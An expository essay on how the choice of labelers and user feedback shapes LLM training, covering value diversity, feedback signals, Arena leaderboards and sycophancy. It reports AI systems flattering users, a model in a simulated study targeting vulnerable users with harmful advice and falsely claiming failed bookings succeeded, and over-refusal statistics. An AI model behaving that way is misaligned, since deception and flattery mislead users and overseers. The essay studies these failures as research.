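The choice of people matters more for some questions than for others. Before the conversations in PRISM, participants rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that a chatbot be factual, fluent, helpful and so on. Those three qualities averaged 86 to 89, and most people gave similar answers. When Kirk and colleagues asked whether a chatbot should reflect the participant's own values, the average was 54 and the answers varied widely.

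People who agree that facts matter may still disagree about which reply is factual. In POPQUORN, 459 people answered questions by highlighting text in a passage, and their accuracy varied with education, age and race. Pei and Jurgens link some of these gaps to unequal schooling. The answers can be checked against the passage, but the offensiveness ratings have no such reference for deciding, for example, whether a joke about religion is offensive. A developer can therefore correct reading errors with training, better instructions or more annotators without losing anyone's norms.

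The PRISM researchers sought out such subjects by asking participants to have some conversations about their values and some about matters on which their community disagreed. Many talked about abortion, gender identity and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The model rankings changed with the type of conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well on controversial subjects but not when people could talk about anything, while the reverse was true of Anthropic's Claude 2. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants also asked versions of "Does God exist?", and Kirk and colleagues found that people's preferences differed even when their questions were the same.

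Labels can also agree when the norms behind them differ. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked students at MIT and professionals in India to describe the values in a history tutor's answers. Both groups often wrote "bias", but the students mostly meant racial and cultural framing, while the professionals mostly meant religious and colonial bias. The pilot was small and the groups were unrepresentative, but an agreement score would have counted these uses of "bias" as the same judgment.

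The largest survey of this kind is reported in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Meta, recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel or writing help, and chose among four replies to each. One reply came straight from a Llama model, and the researchers had selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced.

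Most of the prompts tested two contrasts that political scientists use to compare cultures: secular and rational values versus traditional and religious ones, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first. Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 and averaged each person's scores. In all five countries, most people were near the middle, but a substantial share fell in each of the four corners that the two contrasts define. Knowing someone's country would therefore not reveal which kind of reply they wanted.

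Some of this spread is probably noise. Each participant saw only about seven prompts for each contrast. If participants clicked at random among the three selected replies, a quarter of them would average below 0.3 or above 0.7 on seven prompts. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the plain Llama reply, including those made by people content with the default. The survey gives good reason to think that people within a country want different things, but it probably overstates how many hold firm and distinctive views.

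### When the candidate replies share the same values

A pool can reveal a preference only if one of the candidate replies satisfies it. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want the reply to mention the comfort of faith, and others would want secular reassurance. If the model offers four secular replies, religious raters can only choose the one they mind least. The dataset then records a preference about tone or length, so the reward model learns nothing about the raters' wish for a mention of faith.

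To see how often this happens, the researchers gave the survey's prompts to 21 leading models. They used another model to classify the replies, after checking that it was right on 80 to 91% of the selected replies. In English, nearly all the models had average scores on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of the human participants had scores in the range the models covered. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models leaned the other way.

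Developers usually get several candidate replies by asking a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words. On average, only 15% of sets of four such replies included one expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. More randomness did not reliably help, because it varied the wording more than the values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write all four replies together and make them "represent diverse values". The figures rose to 60% and 53%, although the request did not mention traditional or survival values.

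They then tested what a model could learn from each kind of candidate reply. They took PRISM's opening prompts and replaced the human raters with an automatic judge that always favored one value, such as tradition. Fine-tuning barely moved the trained model toward that value when the replies came from one model answering repeatedly or from PRISM's original 21 models. When one model had written a deliberately varied set, the fine-tuned model beat the original in roughly 70 to 90% of comparisons. These rates do not predict how real people would react, because the same judge both chose the replies and graded the results. But the test does isolate the effect of the candidates, and it shows that even a rater with perfectly consistent traditional values could teach a model almost nothing from the first two kinds of replies.

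This limits what anyone can conclude when two pools agree, as OpenAI's training and held-out labelers did. If a company recruited a far more varied pool but kept its old method of writing candidates, it could see the same agreement and wrongly conclude that the make-up of the pool doesn't matter.

Zhang and colleagues used varied candidate replies to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, three of the four replies came from the new method and one was an ordinary Llama reply. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, whereas in PRISM each prompt had a single annotator. Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons, which may help to separate dislike of a reply's values from dislike of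 its style. The candidates are still limited to the range of values a model generates. In the earlier test, even the varied sets lacked a traditional reply 40% of the time.

### What to check in a given pool

A developer can start by naming the population the pool should represent and comparing the pool with it. Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing from survey research by setting quotas for each group and recruiting through several channels to reach people one platform would miss. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 5% of the pool, the developer can count its labels twice. Weighting can't add the views of a group that is absent, and it magnifies the quirks of a group with two or three members. For example, PRISM's participants were all English speakers on one crowdwork platform, so no reweighting could show what people who speak only Hindi would have preferred.

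A comparison can detect smaller gaps between groups when more people label each item. With five older and five younger people, the typical chance error in the measured gap is about 31 points, so a single item couldn't reliably show the 20-point gap in the earlier example. With 23 from each group, about the size of DICES's racial groups, the error is 14 points, and with 100 it is 7. Ten people per prompt, as in the shared part of Community Alignment, are enough to show that people disagree about a question, but usually too few to show which groups are on each side. Averaging over many prompts helps if a group leans the same way on all of them, but it can hide a sharp disagreement about a few.

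Since recruiting many labelers is expensive, Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest having a broad pool label a small set of items first, then recruiting people who vary in the traits that affected the labels. This requires keeping each person's labels, because an average of 3 out of 5 could come from general indifference or from an even split between 1s and 5s. Xu and colleagues note that HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, originally included only the average of its annotators' scores and later added the individual ones.

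The items also need checking. A developer can count how many prompts concern subjects on which the groups might differ, then read the candidate replies to see whether they differ in position or only in wording. For abstract words such as "helpful", Ghafouri and colleagues recommend a technique from educational testing called differential item functioning analysis. It identifies items that two groups answer differently even though their members answer the rest alike, which can be a sign that the groups understand the question differently. A cheaper test is to ask a few people from each group to write the reply they would have wanted. If their replies take positions that none of the candidates take, the developer needs new candidates before hiring more labelers.

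## Collecting feedback from users of a deployed model

Unlike a labeler, a user who asks about a sister's birthday dinner has a real need and knows things about the family that never appear in the conversation, so the user's feedback can give a developer information that no labeler has. But this feedback is harder to turn into training data. The user has no rating instructions and normally sees only one reply, so a thumbs-up doesn't show whether another reply would have been better.

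### How reactions become training data

| Signal | What the user does | What it can supply for training |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | Rates a single reply | A good or bad label for that reply |
| Side-by-side choice | Picks one of two replies | A comparison, like a labeler's |
| Later message | Rephrases, corrects, complains or gives thanks | A label for the previous reply, and sometimes a description of a better one |
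| Edit | Rewrites the reply | A comparison that the rewritten version wins |
| Mouse movement | Scrolls, pauses and points | A guess about which reply the user preferred |

*Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes ChatGPT's feedback features as of May 2023. Users could give a thumbs up or down, add a comment, or ask for a second reply and mark it as better, worse or the same. A year later, ChatGPT sometimes showed two replies and asked users to choose between them. OpenAI combined user reports of false answers with more comparisons from labelers to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely to invent facts.

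In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain how Meta turned reactions to single replies into a reward. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold a reply to add a heart. The researchers labeled a reply 1 if it had a heart and 0 if it didn't, then trained a model to predict the probability of a heart from the conversation. Only about 0.1% of replies had a heart, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million examples. During reinforcement learning, they combined the predicted probability with separate scores for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgments.

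A zero in this data seldom means that the user disliked the reply, because most satisfied users don't leave hearts either. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a chat warmly. The heart model predicted reactions well across ten versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the change in the rate of hearts. But a correct answer about a tax form may completely satisfy a user who leaves no heart, and rewarding approval can also reward flattery, a problem that led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

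Later messages are more informative. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) divides them into praise and four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for missing information. If the user writes, "You never said whether I was wrong," the developer learns that the reply failed and what it lacked. But someone still has to find such messages among millions. In conversations the researchers had fully labeled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged was not feedback.

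Edits show what the user wanted in even more detail, but many reflect personal taste. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that inferred a writer's preferences from edits and gave those preferences to an otherwise unchanged model, which keeps one writer's habits from becoming the default for everyone.

Collecting mouse movements requires no extra effort from the user. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid crowdworkers as they asked chatbots questions, and estimated their gaze from webcams. In 695 side-by-side comparisons, models that used only the text predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. Adding mouse and gaze data to the best model raised its accuracy to 64%, and the mouse data helped more than the gaze data. Workers tended to read further into replies they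 liked, which meant scrolling when the replies were long.

The researchers then trained eight small language models on predicted preferences. Predictions that used mouse data but no gaze data raised the models' average score by 0.35 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. Another model did the scoring. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each task and rate every reply, so the mouse movements of ordinary users may reveal less. A person may also linger over a passage because it is confusing.

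### Where users and labelers disagree

*BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes how Meta checked users' ratings of an earlier chatbot, which it had opened to the public, against crowdworkers' judgments of the same messages. The crowdworkers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. However, three crowdworkers judged each message, and the researchers recorded a dislike if any one of them disliked it, which made agreement with users' dislikes more likely.

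If each of three workers independently dislikes a message with probability p, the chance that at least one dislikes it is 1 − (1 − p)³. This equals 79% when p is about 0.41, so a single crowdworker might have agreed with fewer than half of the users' dislikes. By the same calculation, a single worker would have agreed with 89% of the likes. Real workers' judgments overlap, so the true rate for dislikes probably lies between 41% and 79%. Some of the disagreement may come from users who rated messages maliciously, but users may also have noticed failures that an outsider could not see.

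The difference in norms is clearer with refusals. Han and colleagues found that their heart model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data barely helped, so they relied on the separate safety score to counteract this. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. When they read examples, they saw users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. Labelers instructed to mark down harmful replies would have taught the model to refuse those requests.

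Some users express disapproval of a refusal by leaving. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) compared conversations in which a model refused a prompt with conversations in which the same model answered a nearly identical one. Because models choose their words with some randomness, chance partly determines which users receive a refusal. Kireyev had enough data for a precise estimate in 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

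In one of those six, users seemed, if anything, more likely to continue after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the same request. A user who sends another message may therefore be content or still trying to get an answer, and one who leaves may be annoyed or have everything they need. Training a model to keep people talking would discourage refusals in some products, whether or not the refusals were right.

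### What the signals are worth

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They took conversations from two public collections: WildChat, where people used ChatGPT models for free in exchange for sharing their logs, and LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were mostly trying out models. GPT-4o-mini wrote new replies to the requests that had led to complaints, either with or without seeing the complaint. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on sets of 20,000 conversations and tested them on 80 short questions (MT-Bench) and 500 longer, more complex ones (WildBench).

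Replies written to address the complaint gave better results on the short questions in three of four comparisons, but worse results on the complex questions in all four. In the worst case, the WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that the complex questions already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow stated ones less closely.

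Wang and colleagues did raise WildBench scores with complaints, by using them differently. They treated the reply that had drawn the complaint as a bad example and a new reply from the model itself as a good one. The best scores of their two main models rose from 48.7 to 51.7 and from 55.1 to 58.4. But when they applied the method to a dataset in which GPT-4 had rated the replies, the scores rose to 50.9 and 59.3. The method works, but these results give little reason to think that the users contributed anything GPT-4 could not.

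In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that users contribute information that models used as judges often miss. They planted errors in 2,000 replies, such as deleting a crucial condition from a database command, and asked models to revise the replies with and without simulated feedback. A large model fixed 96% of the errors with feedback and 86% without, while a small one fixed 78% with feedback and 43% without. With complaints from 1,000 real conversations, the figures were 89% and 70% for the large model and 53% and 26% for the small one.

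The researchers then picked out the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had solved the problem. In the real conversations, a strong model acting as judge preferred that revision 34% of the time when the large model had written it and 54% of the time when the small model had. The judge could declare a tie, so it did not necessarily prefer the worse reply in the remaining cases. Still, a developer who relied on such a judge could easily conclude that useful feedback was worthless.

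The results with planted errors are stronger evidence than those from real conversations. Human checkers and the automatic grader agreed well on whether a revision had removed a planted error (0.81 after correcting for chance), but poorly on whether it had solved a real user's problem (0.24). The models also had the feedback in context when they revised their replies, so the experiment doesn't show how much they would retain after training.

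The grader counted a problem as solved if the revision did what the user had asked, while the judge saw only the original question. This also makes their disagreements harder to interpret when the feedback is about norms. If the user replies, "You should be on my side," the grader would count a revision that takes the user's side as solving the problem. A judge that prefers the earlier, balanced reply may be applying a different norm rather than missing an error.

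Much of the feedback a user gives should not change how a model behaves toward other people. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then complains that it isn't vegan. When they used a model to sort real complaints, it classified only 48% as ones that should apply to everyone who asked the same question. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its classifications.

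*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into training. Its system splits each message into parts and sorts them into three categories. A "fix" is something every valid answer needs, such as a factual correction. A "spec" is an optional refinement, such as an analogy from cooking. The third category is everything else, such as an unrelated request for a poem, and the model learns nothing from it. One added component learns the fixes as default behavior, and another determines whether a refinement suits the current request.

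The original model sorts user feedback using only the norms it has already learned. If a user complains that the reply about the dinner should have said plainly that they were wrong, the model has to classify plain speaking as either part of any valid answer or just this user's taste. Li and colleagues report strong results on two feedback benchmarks, but good scores there would not show whether the model had classified such a complaint correctly.

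### Who gives feedback

Chang and colleagues write that only 1 to 3% of users give explicit feedback, such as a thumbs up or down. They took the figure from Wang and colleagues, who took it from a 2024 blog post by Nebuly, a company that sells software for analyzing chatbot use. The figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 Google developers who used a coding assistant for nine weeks. They used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. An automatic classifier found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, nearly all of it negative. Visitors to BlenderBot 3 rated about 7% of its messages and gave slightly more likes than dislikes. A team that switches from collecting button ratings to analyzing users' later messages may therefore record far more complaints even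 if users' satisfaction hasn't changed.

Users give little feedback partly because of the interface. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, cite a dataset in which about 4% of a million ChatGPT conversations contained feedback, often as vague as "wrong". They interviewed 16 regular users about what kept them from giving feedback, then built an interface to address those barriers. In a test with 20 people, participants gave more and better feedback with it than in ordinary ChatGPT.

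A low response rate does harm mainly when the people who respond differ from everyone else. Suppose 1,000 users each have one conversation, and 900 quiet users give feedback 1% of the time while 100 eager users give it 10% of the time. The developer can expect 9 ratings from the quiet users and 10 from the eager ones. The overall response rate is 1.9%, but the eager users supply about 53% of the feedback despite being a tenth of the total. If the eager users had five conversations each, they would supply 50 of 59 ratings, or about 85%.

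Now suppose that 60% of quiet users and 30% of eager users prefer a candid reply to a reassuring one. Then 57% of all users prefer candor, but if each user has one conversation, only 44% of the feedback favors it (5.4 + 3 = 8.4 ratings out of 19). A reward model fitted to this feedback would rank the reassuring reply higher, and collecting ten times as much feedback would not help. The developer could count each quiet user's rating ten times, but this works only if the quiet users who respond have the same preferences as those who don't.

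There is little evidence on how people who give feedback differ from other users. The most useful source is Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey of 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, which found that daily users were more likely to give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Both associations were weak, and the sample was not representative because the researchers recruited partly through AI forums and sought out people who had given feedback. Those who had written comments mostly wanted to improve the system's performance, and expressing social or ethical concerns was the least common motive.

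No study appears to have compared the norms of users who give feedback with those of users who don't. People who don't use the chatbot can't give feedback, and their opinions may differ from those of both groups. Users who coordinate can also distort any feedback channel that is open to everyone.

### Public voting sites

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, collects votes from anyone who visits. A visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and picks the better reply. The site turns the votes into scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time. Willison (2025) describes the voters as a large community of model enthusiasts and notes that investors judge billions of dollars of spending by these scores.

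The voters ask their own questions without a labeling guide, as users do, but compare two replies like labelers. Many come to test models rather than to get help, and they vote alone, so the ranking records a crowd's preferences rather than a norm. The voters, too, dislike refusals. Kireyev cites Pasch's (2025) analysis of about 50,000 votes, in which replies that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time and other replies won 36%. Pasch did not adjust for differences between the prompts, so the refusals may not explain the whole gap.

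In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticize the site for letting a few companies test many versions of a model privately and withdraw the scores they didn't like. They report that one company tested 27 versions before a release. Picking the highest score favors lucky versions as well as good ones. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a typical chance error of 10 points, the highest would be about 20 points too high on average.

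Arena replied that any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated the advantage from this testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to win 51.6% of the time against an equal model. New votes after release shrink the advantage toward zero. Arena said an estimate of more than 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily. It also promised that when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

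New votes remove the effect of luck, as Arena says, but not the advantage of a version that voters really prefer. Arena considers it a benefit that its site helps companies find such versions. However, a company that submits 27 versions differing mainly in tone and releases the winner has let the site's visitors choose how its chatbot will speak to everyone else.

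## Detecting when user feedback teaches approval or engagement

A thumbs-up may mean that a reply was correct, that it was pleasant to read, or both. Training on thumbs data can improve a chatbot because good replies often please people. But a model can get more thumbs-ups by agreeing with users, which is often easier than answering better. The harder a developer trains on such a signal, the more it matters what the signal rewards besides quality.

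Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a slight lean among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Take the simplest case of their idealized RLHF, in which all agreeable replies have one score and all candid replies another. Training then changes the odds of an agreeable reply as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × score gap)

β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores. Suppose the chatbot takes the user's side about the sister's birthday dinner in 30% of its replies, and 60 of 100 users prefer replies that do, which gives a score gap of 0.41. After training with β = 1, the chatbot takes the user's side 39% of the time. With β = 5, it does so 76% of the time, and with β = 10, 96%, although 40 of the 100 users still want candor.

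Comparing average scores can miss the problem, because even if candid replies score higher on average, a few agreeable replies with very high scores can dominate once training optimizes the score strongly enough. But the same biased signal barely changes a model that almost never endorses false claims, because training has few such replies to reinforce. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, score gaps were common, and their direction predicted whether agreement rose or fell.

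### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a rollback that took about a day.

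During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

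Giving thumbs ratings more weight could raise a flattering reply's total score above a candid one's, even if no signal becomes worse. Suppose the primary signal scores the candid reply 0.3 points higher, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 points higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the candid reply scores 0.14 points higher overall (0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.5). If they make up 40%, the flattering reply scores 0.02 points higher.

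OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no comparison of the model with and without the thumbs signal, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from users' ratings.

The account is more informative about why the checks failed. The automated evaluations looked good, and so did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The test therefore measured much the same approval that the new signal rewarded, so a sycophantic model would probably pass it.

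Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for the model discouraged it. When OpenAI had to choose, it followed the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and invite volunteers to try some versions early. Volunteers can explain what bothers them, which users can't do with a click, but people who choose to give feedback may not resemble other users.

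### Fifteen versions tuned for engagement

Unlike OpenAI, which did not set out to make ChatGPT flattering, Meta set out to make its social chatbots engaging. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is an unusually detailed record of the results. It describes 15 versions of a model that plays AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and eight followed by April 2025. In week-long A/B tests, the team measured how regularly people engaged with the characters (breadth) and how much engagement there was among those who engaged at all (depth). Seven of the eight launched versions raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

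Most of the reward came from trained annotators, whom Meta asked to rank replies by how engaging they were. A labeler pool can evidently teach engagement too, if the company asks labelers to judge it.

Version 12 (V12) was the exception. Before each release, the team checked how often its reward models scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's. Successful versions usually won 50 to 65% of these comparisons on user traffic. V12 won 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, which came from testers and specialists. When real users tried it, breadth hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. V12's replies scored higher with the reward model, but people did not find them more engaging. Emoji use had also jumped in V11 and V12.

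Meta has since aimed to keep the win rate below 65%, and ideally around 60%. The next three versions stayed within the limit and raised engagement again, but one failure is weak evidence for an exact threshold. The limit also guards only against versions that fail to engage people. If V12's emoji and enthusiasm had kept users chatting longer, Meta would have counted it as a success by its main measures.

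The team also trained models to predict users' own reactions, such as a thumbs-up or another message within ten minutes. These predictions largely agreed with the annotators' preferences, but Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable as a direct reward, for several reasons:

- Users often ignore a clarifying question and reward the final answer, so the thumbs model favored long answers over questions.
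- Users tend to give a thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when the chatbot is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the thumbs model favored flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, such as making images. A reward model can therefore predict reactions by recognizing the activity, without judging the reply.
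- A user who is already happy may reward whatever comes next, so the score partly reflects earlier messages.

The second problem matches what Meta's other team saw when users left hearts to end a chat warmly. Nie and colleagues kept two of the predictions, but only to help choose replies to use as training examples.

Over the 15 versions, the share of the chatbot's replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, while the share with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%. On user traffic, refusals of harmless requests fell from over 20% to under 5%. On internal traffic, they peaked above 30% in V5 and V6 before settling around 20%.

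Meta presents all of this as improvement. Fewer needless refusals surely are an improvement, but the other two changes are harder to judge. A reply telling the user that the sister deserved a phone call could count as preachy, and a reply that takes the user's side could count as positive. Meta's main listed response measures don't include sycophancy, so we can't use them to tell whether a chatbot stopped lecturing people or stopped disagreeing with them.

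### When only a few users reward harmful replies

A/B tests and response measures like Meta's average over many users, which can hide behavior that affects only a few of them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this danger with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). Other language models played the users and rated the replies of a small, safety-trained Llama model. The researchers repeatedly trained the Llama model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

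The experiments used four kinds of conversation: users wanted support for a harmful habit, asked whether to try something harmful, raised political questions, or tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. In each setting, the model learned within a few rounds to do whatever earned good ratings. It encouraged drug use and endorsed extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through, which worked because users could not see the tool's error message.

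At first, every simulated user rewarded such behavior. In the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers then reduced the share of users who did so to 2%, while the other 98% rewarded sound advice. The model used the users' descriptions to distinguish the two groups and encouraged harmful habits only among the 2%. An audit of 100 random conversations would include about two of these users, and the average satisfaction score would look excellent.

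Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up as much as 75% of the data, it did little to stop the harmful advice, but it did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A developer relying on those tests would have seen progress.
- They had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

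The experiment shows what this kind of training can do, but it is weaker evidence of how often that happens. The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward harm and wrote in many of the descriptions that the user was gullible, although they report similar results without that hint. They trained small models, and no real people took part.

Users and labelers also differ in a way that has nothing to do with their values. A user both writes the message and rates the reply, so a model can learn which kind of user rewards which kind of answer. It normally has no information about the labeler who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that labelers share. Williams and colleagues note that this protection largely disappears when labelers chat with the model themselves, as Anthropic's early workers did.

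### What people click and what they endorse

There is evidence from social media that engagement can differ from what people want. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected two sets of tweets for each person: ten chosen by Twitter's ranking, which predicts what users will react to, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. They asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like each one.

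Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Among political tweets, they liked the ranked ones less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the ranked ones were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. A company that looked only at time spent would have concluded that its users wanted the angrier tweets.

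Asking people what they want has its own bias. When the researchers rebuilt each person's list from tweets that person said they valued, it contained less anger and less hostility between political camps. But almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so a larger selection might have given a better result.

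A newer study suggests that some reactions are better evidence of people's values than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values 715 Americans said they held with the values in posts on X (formerly Twitter). People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those in posts the ranking promoted. Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies hardly did. For Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative, perhaps because people reply to posts that annoy them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The finding about replies is tentative because the study had only 961 reactions from 149 people, and about 7% of them were replies.

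These figures do not apply directly to chatbots, since a feed selects posts that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes its own responses. But a developer who rewards a chatbot for getting another message faces the same ambiguity as X, because annoyed users also keep writing.

### Labelers reward agreement too

Replacing users with labelers does not stop feedback from rewarding agreement. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's early helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and fitted a statistical model to predict which reply the labeler chose. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about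 6 percentage points.

The researchers then compared how the reward model behind Claude 2 scored replies that corrected a user's misconception and replies that persuasively agreed with it. The agreeable reply scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45% of the time. The 95% figure overstates the bias because the researchers had picked each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts and compared it with a short correction that gave no reasons. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so at least some of their errors came from failing to spot a falsehood rather than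 from enjoying agreement.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) allows a more direct comparison of sources. The researchers used an automatic grader to score how much each reply in three public datasets agreed with the user. For each dataset, they took the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

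| Judges | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Across all claims, excluding the many ties, the crowdworkers and the Arena visitors both chose the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the Community Alignment annotators. Much of this preference was harmless, because the user was often right. But when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships, the Arena visitors favored agreement far more than the crowdworkers did. The question about the sister would fall into this category if the user insisted on having done nothing wrong.

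The 20-point difference suggests that the source of feedback matters most for questions where flattery does the most damage. But the prompts, replies and instructions differed as well as the judges. For example, Anthropic had told its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the requests themselves, which made their role more like a user's.

User and labeler preferences may also cause less sycophancy than people assume. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five. Most of the sycophancy came from the text used in pretraining and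 the example conversations used to teach the models to follow instructions.

The study shows that sycophancy in a finished model is not evidence that its users or labelers taught it. The study's models learned from fixed sets of comparisons, so it does not show how live thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have affected them.

### Sycophancy in current models

*Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the opinion implied in the user's prompt. Scores in ordinary conversation varied widely among current flagship models, from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to +28 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2. All 18 models became much more likely to go along with a doubtful claim when the user gave an instruction instead of chatting.

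*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) examined 54 models from eight companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy in newer models, which a strong industry-wide pull toward flattery should have produced. Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, some of them after talking to a chatbot. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's initial leaning. The gap was 59 points for a version instructed to be more sycophantic, and people found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

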